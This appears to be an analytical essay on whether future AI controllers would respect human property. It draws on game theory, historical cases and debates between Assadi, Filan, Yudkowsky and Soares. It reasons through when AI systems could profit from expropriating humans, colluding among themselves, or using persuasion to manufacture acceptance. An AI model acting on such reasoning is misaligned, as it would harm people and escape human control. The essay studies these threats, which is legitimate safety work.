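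The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by ems, computer emulations of human brains. He hoped that ordinary humans would become the retirees of that economy. He thought ems might be reluctant to expropriate them if both groups relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and many ems kept direct social ties to humans. Bryan Caplan, who quotes the passage at Econlib (2016), thinks this argument is much weaker than it looks.

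Pensioners have advantages that human owners might lack. They vote, and many have working children who might have to support them if the pensions stopped. Workers also expect to retire themselves. Hanson concedes that ems don't expect to become human, but adds that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. His ems might at least remember human friends and relatives, whereas an AI system trained from scratch would have no human family.

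The comparison also assumes the law stays the same. Suppose human claims cost each AI system 2 percent of its income every year, and a system that dodged them would lose 5 percent in fines and lost business. Each system acting alone would pay. But if the systems could jointly abolish the claims at a one-time cost of 0.5 percent of income each, all of them would gain.

The engineer can't abolish pensions by herself, and a political party that tried would lose the votes of pensioners and of many people who have elderly parents or expect to grow old. Human votes could protect human owners in the same way only if the AI systems running the state obeyed the result. Constitutional guarantees would also depend on the AI systems having their own reasons to uphold them.

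### What happened to the landed nobility

European nobles are a rough precedent for owners who keep their legal privileges while the economy comes to depend on them less. In Britain, cheap imported grain reduced farm rents from the late 1870s, while fortunes from industry and finance kept growing. In 1909, the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government then threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote them, and the Lords accepted the Parliament Act 1911, which ended their power to block money bills and limited them to delaying most others.

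Hereditary peers kept their titles and seats in the Lords for most of a century after they lost the power to block taxes on their estates. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on property at death, rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Parliament did not remove the peers from the Lords until 1999, and it let 92 of them stay.

The vote was spreading to working men over the same decades, which could also explain the Lords' defeat, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of economic decline on political standing. The state didn't confiscate the estates outright, and some of the families are still very rich. But the peers had options that human owners would probably lack, such as marrying into industrial fortunes or going into business themselves.

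In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that French peasants resented the dues they owed to nobles all the more because the nobles had stopped governing the countryside. Lords had once kept order and administered justice. By the eighteenth century, royal officials did most of that work, but peasants still paid the lords. Humans who lived off shares in an AI-run economy would be in the same position as those later nobles. If AI systems had any view about who deserved the income, it might not favour the owners.

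### Manufactured approval

Human acceptance might remain valuable to a controller for a long time, at least while people could still make trouble. A controller could win acceptance by honouring people's claims, but it could also take their property and persuade them that this was right. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are good at persuasion.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something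 unrelated to politics, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but these debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. Of the participants who started out against a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

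The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims moved opinion further. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

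In the remaining experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI by about 21 pence.

Most of this wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new donation either.

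One conversation therefore doesn't produce lasting consent, but a controller could keep talking to people. Six replies of average length total about 1,800 words, which cost very little to generate, so an AI could have such a conversation with everyone every week. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

The participants were also paid volunteers discussing public policy. It would probably be harder to persuade someone that a controller was right to take her pension. Other AI systems might make it harder still by arguing her side, if they could reach her. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that those who build and control persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. A singleton could ensure that she heard only its case.

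If persuasion does work, it limits how large C can be. Suppose the controller would lose 10 a year from disobedience. With δ at 0.95, that loss is worth 190, so the controller would not take property to gain 100. But if it could restore people's acceptance by spending 2 a year on persuasion, it would do that instead. It would then lose only 38 by taking the property, for an overall gain of 62.

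## Reputation among other AI agents

A controller that could persuade people to accept the loss of their property might still care what other AI systems thought of it. If it relied on them for chips, loans or repairs, and they refused to deal with systems that robbed humans, it would have a reason to respect human property even after humans had stopped being useful to it.

Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire in needs the locals to obey laws that protect him from theft, but doesn't need them to share his values. Hanson thought humans could likewise live well among robots that applied the same laws to humans as to each other. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that people already live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts and treaties. These methods work if each side can roughly predict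 the other and translate what it says.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, at first doubted that law could restrain machines far more powerful than people, but then partly changed her mind. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever the strong rob the weak. An agent that wants to rob a minority must persuade agents with most of the group's power to switch sides at about the same time. Any of them could report it, and the risk grows with each one it approaches. This doesn't depend on human psychology, and the minority can be weak as long as power is spread among many agents who uphold the law. If three agents had as much power as everyone else combined, they could arrange a takeover much more easily than millions could.

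Grace also saw a weak point when society divides cleanly into two groups. Each member of the stronger group can guess that the others will join an attack on the weaker one, and can treat the attack as a special case because no similar line separates anyone else. She concluded that people would be safer among many different kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures. Hanson likewise recommends mixing humans and robots so that many alliances include both.

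### Third-party punishment

In *third-party punishment*, agents punish a wrongdoer who did not wrong them. Human owners who could no longer retaliate would need other AI systems to punish wrongdoers for them.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied communities whose members keep changing partners, so a cheater may never meet his victim again. He showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only his own experience. Members are deterred from cheating because a victim would start cheating his later partners, who would do the same to theirs, until the damage reached the original cheater. The drawback is that one act of cheating can ruin cooperation for everyone.

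Kandori's second result requires more information. Each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with his actions. With labels, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members.

This result is less encouraging for human owners than it sounds, because it covers many outcomes. AI systems could label a controller a thief if it robbed anyone, or only if it robbed another AI system. Either rule could be stable once everybody followed it, and the mathematics doesn't show that the rule protecting humans is more likely.

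*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) examines a similar problem between governments and citizens. Suppose a ruler will fall only if two groups both resist him. He can rob the first group and share the proceeds with the second, which may prefer its share to the risks of resisting. Weingast argues that citizens find it hard to coordinate in defence of their rights without some central arrangement, because their interests differ. It can help if the groups agree in advance which acts they will both resist.

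Human owners would be worse off than either group. Citizens who need help today can offer to help their neighbours against the ruler later, but people with no economic or military power could not make AI systems the same offer.

### How many partners would have to leave

Suppose again that a controller could gain 100 by taking human property, and that its trade with other AI systems is worth 50 a period. With δ at 0.9, its future trade is worth 50 × 0.9/0.1 = 450. If a fraction x of that trade ended permanently, the controller would lose 450x, so it refrains when

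450x ≥ 100.

Partners who accounted for about 22 percent of the trade would therefore be enough to deter it. All the others could ignore the theft.

Even if every partner left, they would have to stay away for at least three periods. If they came back after two, the controller would lose 85.5, which isn't enough. After three, it would lose about 122. If the partners who left accounted for only half the trade, they would have to stay away for six periods.

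The controller might also replace the partners it loses. Suppose partners who account for half the trade left permanently, but those who stayed could make up four-fifths of the lost value. The controller would then lose only 45 and gain 100 from the theft, so it would go ahead. Like Weingast's ruler, it could also give 40 of the stolen 100 to the partners most likely to object. That would cut its own gain to 60, so partners with about 13 percent of the trade could still deter it, but the partners most likely to object would now be profiting from the theft.

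Partners have no obvious reason to leave the controller. Suppose a partner that the controller hasn't robbed earns 5 a period from it, so that the future relationship is worth 45 to the partner. If the partner leaves, it gives up 45 to defend the property of people who can do nothing for it.

A partner might leave a thief if other AI systems also shunned anyone who kept dealing with one. Kandori's labels can work this way, and the partner would then be protecting its own label. But the other systems would first need a rule that counted robbing humans as theft, and this doesn't explain why they would adopt one.

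The partner might also leave because it now expected the controller to rob it too. This wouldn't require the partner to care about humans or about any rule, but the theft would have to be evidence of how the controller treats AI systems.

### Partial and general reputation

A reputation is *partial* if a betrayal damages trust only with the kind of party betrayed, and *general* if it damages trust with everyone. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, used this distinction to answer Bulow and Rogoff's argument that countries can't borrow on their reputation alone. They accept that the argument holds if only lenders care whether a country repays. But a default may also deter a foreign company from drilling for oil there, since the company has to trust the government not to seize the well.

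In their model, nearly all governments are self-interested, but any given government has a small chance of being honest. An honest government suffers badly from breaking any contract, so it never does. Outsiders can't tell the two types apart until a government breaks a contract. After a default, both bankers and oil companies therefore know that the government is self-interested.

This spillover isn't always enough. Suppose the only others who have to trust the government are a second group of bankers, on the same terms as the first. A government that defaults on one group will default on both, because the first default already ruins its reputation. Its gain and its loss from default both double, so the second group makes no difference. Cole and Kehoe get a different result when they add workers, or investors such as the oil company, who produce income for the government every period as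 long as they trust it. The government can then borrow as much as if it could bind itself to repay, even when it is very unlikely to be honest. In a simpler version for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*, they call these "enduring benefits" and contrast them with the transient benefits of borrowing, which end once a country can save for itself.

For an AI controller, trade with other AI systems would play the role of the oil wells. It might provide enduring benefits, but only if the controller expected to keep needing partners. If there is a 10 percent chance each period that the controller will become able to make everything itself, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the value of future trade falls from 450 to about 213. Partners with about 47 percent of the trade would then have to stop trading to deter the controller, up from 22 percent.

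Cole and Kehoe offer Peru as a real example. Alan García became president in 1985, limited foreign debt payments to 10 percent of exports and cancelled the contracts of foreign oil companies. People then moved money out of Peru faster, even though paying less to foreign creditors should have reduced the government's need to take money from anyone else. In 1987, García announced a plan to nationalise banks and insurance companies, so their fears seem to have been justified. Peru is only one case, and its economic crisis gave people other reasons to move their money. The people who moved their money also closely resembled those García had already hurt, because both groups held assets that his government could seize. An AI system watching a human lose his shares might see much less resemblance between itself and the human.

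The model avoids this difficulty through its definition of honesty, since an honest government dislikes breaking any contract. Suppose partners think there are three types of AI controller. The first keeps its promises to everyone, the second keeps them only to other AI systems, and the third cheats anyone when it pays. If either of the last two would rob humans given the chance, partners who see such a robbery can rule out the first type and revise their beliefs:

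| Type of controller | Belief before the theft | Belief after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps promises to everyone | 50% | 0% |
| Keeps promises only to AI systems | 40% | 80% |
| Cheats anyone when it pays | 10% | 20% |

Suppose the partner whose future trade with the controller is worth 45 would instead lose 255 if the controller turned out to be the type that cheats anyone. Before the theft, the partner thinks there is a 10% chance of this, so the relationship is worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 255 = 15 and the partner stays. After the theft, it thinks the chance is 20%, so the relationship is worth 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 255 = −15 and the partner leaves, only to protect itself.

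But if partners had started out thinking that 49 percent of controllers kept promises only to AI systems and 1 percent would cheat anyone, the theft would have raised their estimate of the chance of being cheated only from 1 to 2 percent. The relationship would still be worth about 39, and no partner would leave. So how well reputation protects humans depends mostly on how common it is for AI systems to be trustworthy towards each other but not towards humans.

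### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi expects AI systems to have trouble making that distinction. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. He wants the law to let AI systems own property so that they have something to lose. *The case for AI property rights* ends by recommending Hanson's 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, but Assadi's argument is more detailed.

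Assadi starts from the idea that secure property is a *focal point*, an arrangement that agents settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers in the same country keep to the same side of the road for this reason, even if they dislike each other. He thinks property works similarly and doesn't depend on affection, shared values or owners' ability to defend themselves. If AI systems developed within the human system of property, they would all expect that arrangement, and taking human property would make everybody less sure that it would hold.

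Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer arguments of this kind in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think two AI systems could agree to leave each other's things alone without having to accept that most of the Earth's resources belonged to humans who could do little to resist.

Assadi considers this possibility as one of three rival focal points. AI systems might recognise property only for a single superintelligence, only for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AI systems as such. He replies that most natural divisions in the world never lead to war, and that future conflicts might be between mixed groups of humans and AI systems. He also expects humans and AI systems to become thoroughly mixed, because AI abilities are so uneven that each would need the other for a long time. For example,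 a model that can solve olympiad mathematics may still fail at something a child finds easy.

That argument is reasonable for the early years but weaker for the period in which humans live entirely off what they own. By then, a rule protecting only AI systems would be simple, and unlike a rule based on ability, it would reassure even the least capable AI system that it was protected.

#### War Communism and Alaska

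Assadi's main evidence that agents can't easily do without property is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade. Assadi told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest fell by 40 percent, and Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60 percent of their people. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

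A civil war was going on at the same time, so War Communism can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the workshops, who could respond by producing less, like the zinc producers in Thompson's model. Filan pointed out that owners who produce nothing can't respond that way.

Assadi's second example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next, and would work and invest less.

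The Alaskans would put up some resistance, and Filan added that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place. The gain would also be small compared with the risk, since an equal split would give each of the other Americans a one-time sum of about $3,000. An AI system might not identify with a human owner as a Texan does with an Alaskan, and it would have more reason to take the risk if humans owned a large part of everything.

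*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* uses a more hostile example, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board. It predicts that humans would end up with nearly all the power, though it can't say when or how. The prediction is surely right, but human owners have some advantages over mice. They can sign contracts and argue in court, and they would start out running the institutions that AI systems joined. Britain's hereditary peers also kept much of their property for decades after their political power declined. Even if an arrangement were bound to fail, a human owner would care a great deal whether it lasted five years or a hundred.

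#### Amazon and the ice cream seller

A third argument, from Assadi, is that the weaker party needs to understand only basic trade to be safe from a far more capable one, provided that both grew up in the same system of property. For example, Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people through contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet he is safe from Amazon. Similarly, humans might never follow the deals that AI systems made with each other, but they could still own a house or company shares.

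Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to farm animals instead. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't decide he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. They think AI systems could take from humans and remain trustworthy towards each other, "without any tension or contradiction". Such systems are the second type of controller in the table above, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that all AI systems would much prefer this arrangement.

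Assadi answered that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. He borrowed an example from Grace, who suggested that ants could clean the insides of pipes if we could explain the job and the pay. Filan objected that many animals do seem to understand something like "don't kill me", and people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't respect this rule themselves, so there is no shared rule to break. He added that people never expected to meet anything as far above them as they are above pigs, whereas AI systems would know that more capable systems were coming.

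The beach example is weaker evidence than Assadi suggests, because a state protects the ice cream seller, his fellow citizens can vote and serve on juries, and Amazon would gain almost nothing from his cart. The hen example has the opposite fault, because people don't make contracts with hens. A controller that stopped paying a bond would be breaking a written promise, in a form that AI systems might use with each other every day. Its partners could reasonably worry about that even if they cared no more about humans than a farmer cares about hens. They would probably worry less if the controller used a method that worked only against humans.

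#### A strike by weaker AI systems

Assadi thinks that even if the most capable AI systems had nothing to fear from anyone, they could still refrain from robbing humans because they employed weaker AI systems. In Filan's example, the best systems do 60 percent of all work, weaker ones do 40 percent, and humans do none. If the best systems robbed the humans, the weaker ones might expect the same treatment once they became obsolete, and either stop working or ask for more money.

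The weaker systems wouldn't need to organise a strike, because after the theft each could separately ask for higher pay to cover the new risk. Suppose these systems together cost their employers 100 a period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a lasting pay rise of about 11 percent would cost the employers 100 in present value, which cancels the gain from the theft.

Filan objected that the best systems could rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do with captured land. Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy their computers first. He added that small, cheap models would always suit some repetitive jobs, so the winners would just have to build replacements. They agreed that nobody knows how hard such computers would be to destroy.

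### Mind inspection and joint successors

All these arguments assume that AI systems have to judge each other by past conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, suggesting that AI systems might be able to read each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily check that they were honest. If a partner could see that a controller would never cheat an AI system, it would already know which type in the table it was dealing with, and would learn nothing from watching the controller cheat a human.

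Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that two AI systems could jointly build a third that each trusts to pursue their combined goals. Humans could not take part safely, because they couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them. If the new system replaced its makers, it would be a singleton, and nobody would be left to punish it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a single AI will certainly dominate, but they are skeptical of any plan that requires several AIs to struggle with coordination.

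Assadi's reply draws on bargaining theory, in which fully rational parties can still fail to agree for two main reasons. Each may have information that it can't reveal without weakening its position, and they may be unable to commit to keeping their word later. He doubts that sharing code would solve these problems for AI systems, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If two systems built a third, which he calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement, they would face similar difficulties. One might hide a back door in it that the other might not be skilled enough to find.

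Filan thought AI systems would still have large advantages. Their developers can keep a record of the training data and examine every artificial neuron, and future systems could be designed for easier inspection. Assadi agreed that researchers understand neural networks better than they understand human brains. He also agreed that simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations, to see whether it would commit fraud, would be clearly useful. He was more dismissive of merging two minds into one, and said that nobody averages two models. Developers do average models, as Google did for Gemma 2, but Google's were variants from one training process rather than two systems with rival goals.

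The inspection argument is probably right about some pairs of AI systems. Two copies of the same model, for example, might have little to hide from each other. But inspection is likely to be hardest when the inspected system is more capable than the inspector, which is also when the inspector most needs it. A weaker AI system would then be in much the same position as a human, unable to tell whether a stronger system had deceived it. Both would have to judge the stronger system by its record, including its record with humans. So reputation could still matter among weaker AI systems even if the strongest ones no longer used it, and the weaker systems are the ones whose wage demands matter in the strike argument.

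Assadi doesn't claim that any of this makes people safe. He guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be about 5 to 10 percent if governments followed his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These estimates leave out smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them.

### Tasmania and the Cherokees

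Assadi also tests his view against cases in which a powerful society met a much weaker one, and argues that total expropriation was rare. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948, and the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax northern China instead of turning it into pasture. These conquerors needed people to farm, pay taxes and help govern, so the cases mostly support the argument from dependence. They are weak evidence of how conquerors treat people they don't need.

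Assadi finds the case of Tasmania most troubling. Its people had been cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years and had much simpler tools than the British who arrived around 1800. The colonists killed many of them in scattered fighting and moved most of the survivors to an island settlement, where many died. People of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent still live in the state, but the expropriation was close to total. Assadi points to the enormous difference in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. He also says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with.

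That last claim seems too strong. In the early 1830s, the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the remaining Tasmanian groups, and he persuaded many of them to leave. Some historians think he promised that they could return. The Tasmanians had no one who would make the colonists keep such a promise. Other colonists had no reason to stop trading with a settler who had taken Tasmanian land.

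The Cherokees did share institutions with the people who robbed them. Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to take up American farming methods, which would let them live on much less land. Many Cherokees did so, and they adopted a government similar to the American one. They also signed treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. Settlers moved in anyway, Andrew Jackson's government abandoned Jefferson's policy, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to leave.

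Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west saw that the United States broke its promises, so they fought where they might have negotiated. If he is right, the United States was harmed by the damage to its reputation, but the harm came from other tribes. White Americans didn't conclude that their own farms were unsafe or stop lending to one another, and many were eager to buy the land. The damage to its reputation was only partial, which suggests that AI systems could break their promises to humans for a long time without making other AI systems' property less secure.

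Jefferson's policy isn't very reassuring for human owners either. Assadi describes it as a "semi-coerced sale" in which a tribe might have kept about a tenth of its land. He thinks it was economically rational, though not necessarily just. If the better-behaved controller takes 90 percent, most owners would see little difference between the two policies.

Filan also pointed out that one theft can lead to others. If each of 200 independent AI systems has a 0.5 percent chance of ever starting to expropriate humans, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi answers that AI systems might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers. But the federal government had the power to remove the settlers and chose not to.

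### Payments that depend on what others expect

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a case in which third-party punishment works entirely in favour of people with nothing to offer. In their example, a few people own the robots. The owners value each other's cooperation, and each will cooperate only with those who make a yearly payment to the rest of the population. Every owner therefore pays to keep the cooperation of the others. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium". AI controllers could in principle be in the same position as the robot owners.

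Tax enforcement already works in a similar way. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue him. They keep paying because the same would happen to them if they stopped. Trammell and Ho add that no law of nature prevents today's transfers to pensioners and disabled people from continuing indefinitely.

But almost any payment could be part of such an equilibrium. With δ at 0.9, the controller whose trade is worth 50 a period would pay up to 45 a period if missing a payment meant losing all its partners for good. The same threat would support a payment of 2, or a payment to something other than humans. It would also be an equilibrium for the controllers to pay nothing and expect nothing of each other.

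Trammell and Ho say the arrangement could fail through a shock to the "history of play" or through renegotiation. An accident might cause one controller to miss a payment. To punish it, the others would have to stop trading with a useful partner over a debt to people they didn't care about. If they overlooked the missed payment, another controller might miss one on purpose. The controllers could also renegotiate to avoid this problem, agreeing to end the payments and keep trading. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an equilibrium.

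Existing property claims are probably more secure than a yearly gift. AI systems could cancel the gift without changing anything else, but a rule that cancelled human-owned shares would have to distinguish them from shares that AI systems owned. This would be harder if both were listed in the same registries and handled by the same courts, though a computer could easily separate them if the records showed which owners were human.

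### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to study how existing AI systems use reputation, though the agents in these experiments have little in common with a superintelligent controller. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had copies of the same language model play a donor game, in which one agent could give up some of its resources and another received twice that amount. Donors saw information about how the recipient had treated others. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents could see their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, and only the Claude groups improved further when agents could spend resources to punish each other. These models are now old, but the result suggests that AI systems with the same information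 about reputation may use it very differently.

A boycott also requires agents to agree that refusing to help a wrongdoer is justified. Pires and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help someone else. The models largely agreed when the other person had a good reputation, but disagreed much more when that person had a bad one. If AI traders disagreed similarly, a system that refused to deal with a thief might damage its own reputation with some of its partners.

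In tests, teams of language-model agents have also worked together to exploit software vulnerabilities. These agents had no property or lasting business relationships to lose, so the tests are very weak evidence about how long-lived AI owners would behave.

There is some evidence that language models favour AI sources over human ones. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of items, such as two products, with one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models picked the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. They may have been responding only to style, and a preference for a style does not imply indifference to theft. Even so, if AI systems chose suppliers or settled disputes partly on written submissions, people who wrote their own could be at a disadvantage.

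A more direct experiment would let agents build up trading relationships and then watch one of their partners break a promise. The victim would be a human in half the runs and another AI system in the other half, with the same contract and the same loss. If the agents withdrew from that partner equally in both cases, that would be evidence that the damage to a promise-breaker's reputation does not depend on who the victim is. Researchers could then let the agents examine each other's instructions before trading, to see whether the victim's identity began to matter more.

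## Precedent for whoever is weaker next

An AI controller that didn't need anyone's trust might still worry about becoming weak itself. A *precedent* is an act that changes which rule others later apply, including to the one who acted. If the controller took human property, it might help establish the rule that the strong may take from the weak, and a stronger AI could later apply that rule to the controller.

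A story collected by the Brothers Grimm has the same logic. A couple make the husband's old father eat behind the stove from a wooden bowl, because his hands shake and he has broken a better one. They bring him back to the table after they find their small son making a wooden trough, which he says is for them to eat from when he is big.

The couple fear the rule their son will follow once he is the strong one, not damage to their reputation with the neighbours. An AI controller could have either worry without the other. If it robbed people anonymously, its trading partners wouldn't know whom to avoid, but every later AI would know that such a robbery had succeeded. If its partners could read its mind and see that it would never cheat another AI, robbing humans wouldn't change their opinion of it, but a successor could still treat it as it had treated humans.

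The two motives also differ in whether the punisher loses or gains. Partners who boycott a thief lose its business, whereas a successor that robs an old AI profits. The threat of robbery is therefore easy to believe, but it is harder to believe that a successor would leave a well-behaved AI alone when it could profit from robbing that AI too.

### Three grades of AI

In his conversation with Filan in February 2026, Assadi imagined a world in which humans no longer work and three grades of AI do everything, from A, the weakest, through B to C, the best. He thought the A systems would oppose taking from humans because the A systems might be next.

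Filan objected that the A systems still do useful work, so the others could take only from those who do none. Assadi replied that a norm of not feeding those who don't work is bad for anyone who plans to retire. The A systems would one day be useless too, but would still own whatever they had saved. They would then be in the humans' position, under a rule they had helped to set up.

Assadi wondered whether AI systems might want to retire, much as some startup founders work hard for ten years in the hope of buying a yacht, but he didn't rely on this. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to do work would prefer that it not want to retire. The argument applies whether or not AI systems want to stop working, but it requires that they become obsolete, have savings, and have goals that last long enough for them to care what happens to those savings. Assadi would give property rights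 only to AI systems with persistent desires.

Suppose an A system will retire next period with savings worth R = 100. Taking from humans would bring it G = 20 today, and its discount factor δ is 0.95. Let p be the amount by which the theft would raise the chance that a successor later takes all its savings. The expected cost of the theft is δpR, so the AI refrains when

δpR ≥ G.

Since δR is 95, p must be at least 20/95, or about 21 percentage points. If human holdings were worth only 1 to the AI, an increase of about one point would be enough.

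This motive therefore becomes stronger as humans become poorer relative to AI systems. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. The dangerous time would be before then, while humans still owned a large share.

A distant retirement weakens the motive. If the AI will retire in ten periods, its savings are worth only about 60 to it today, and the theft would have to raise the risk of expropriation by 33 percentage points to deter it. If it will retire in 32 periods, even certain expropriation wouldn't deter it. Distance would not weaken the motive for an AI that already owned 100 and earned about 5 percent a period on it, because the growth would offset the discounting.

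### Pensions without a government

Economists have studied chains of this kind among people. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether giving is altruism or cooperation among egoists. A simple pension model shows how it could be cooperation. Each person works for one period and is too old to work in the next, and nobody can force the young to feed the old. Some of a worker's food is worth 4 to her but would be worth 8 to someone who has nothing else. With δ at 0.95, receiving that food in old age is worth 7.6 to her today, so she would gladly give up 4 now to get it.

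The old person a young worker feeds will be dead when she needs help herself, so her help has to come from someone who hasn't started working yet. The arrangement can work if everyone feeds only those old people who followed this same rule when they were young. Each generation obeys because it expects the next one to obey. In the AI version, B respects the savings of its predecessor A if A respected human property, because B's successor C will judge B in the same way.

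*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) applied this reasoning to organisations that outlive their members. Cremer argued that people with finite careers cooperate more when the organisation has no end, and that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Among AI systems, the newest and strongest would have the hardest task, because they would have to hold back despite being the most able to take from others.

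Kandori (1992) showed more generally, in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, that overlapping generations can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods they share are long enough. Like his result on labels, this one is too broad to reassure human owners, because it could also be stable for each generation of AI systems to respect the savings of older AI systems and rob humans. The overlaps might also be short. If a new AI made its predecessor irrelevant within weeks, the predecessor would have little time to respond to what the new one did.

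The savings of retired AI systems cause another problem. Unlike human pensioners, who die, an obsolete AI could keep its property indefinitely, so each new generation would find more to take. Suppose A and B are successive AI systems that would each retire with 100. When B is the strongest, it can take 20 from humans and 100 from A. The most it can lose is its own savings, which are worth 95 to it today. B would therefore take everything even if it were certain to lose its savings as a result. A can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain by leaving humans alone.

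The chain can hold if each generation is much richer than the one before. If B retires with 300, it would be deterred from taking the 120 only if doing so raised its risk by at least 42 points. If savings kept tripling each generation, that threshold would approach 53 points. But if savings only doubled, the sixth generation would take everything whatever the risk, and earlier generations could predict this. An AI economy might grow fast enough for savings to triple, but retired systems would probably invest in the same economy, so their savings would grow too.

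A young generation might also refuse to feed the old, declare the pension scheme over and start a new one. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that if beliefs are rational, any later generation in the same situation as the founders must do as well as the founders did. Similarly, B might take everything from A and from humans, then announce that property would be secure from now on. If C accepted this as a new beginning, B would have lost nothing by the theft.

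### Parties that expect to lose power

Politicians often leave their opponents something because they expect to be in opposition one day. *A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models two parties with a fixed pie to divide in every period. The party in power decides the split, and the parties' strength changes at random. If each party values its first slice more than its last, both would rather share the pie every time than take turns having all of it. They can't sign a binding contract, so the party in power shares only because it expects the other to do so later.

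The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that the ruling party's share depends partly on whether it has been stronger than it is now at any point since it last came to power. A party can therefore keep a good bargain after losing some of the strength that won it, but may not keep it after a change of government. Humans might likewise get generous terms while they are still in charge and lose them when AI systems take over.

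In this model, the weak party can regain power. Humans would not regain it once AI systems had far surpassed them, and neither would an obsolete AI. B therefore has to fear C, which was never its opponent and owes it nothing, rather than the parties it might rob. The pension model fits this situation more closely.

*The dynamics of political compromise* also finds that requiring a supermajority can reduce compromise. This may be because a party that the rules already protect has less to fear if cooperation breaks down. If so, separate guarantees for the savings of obsolete AI systems could backfire on humans, because those systems would have less reason to care how anyone treated other weak owners.

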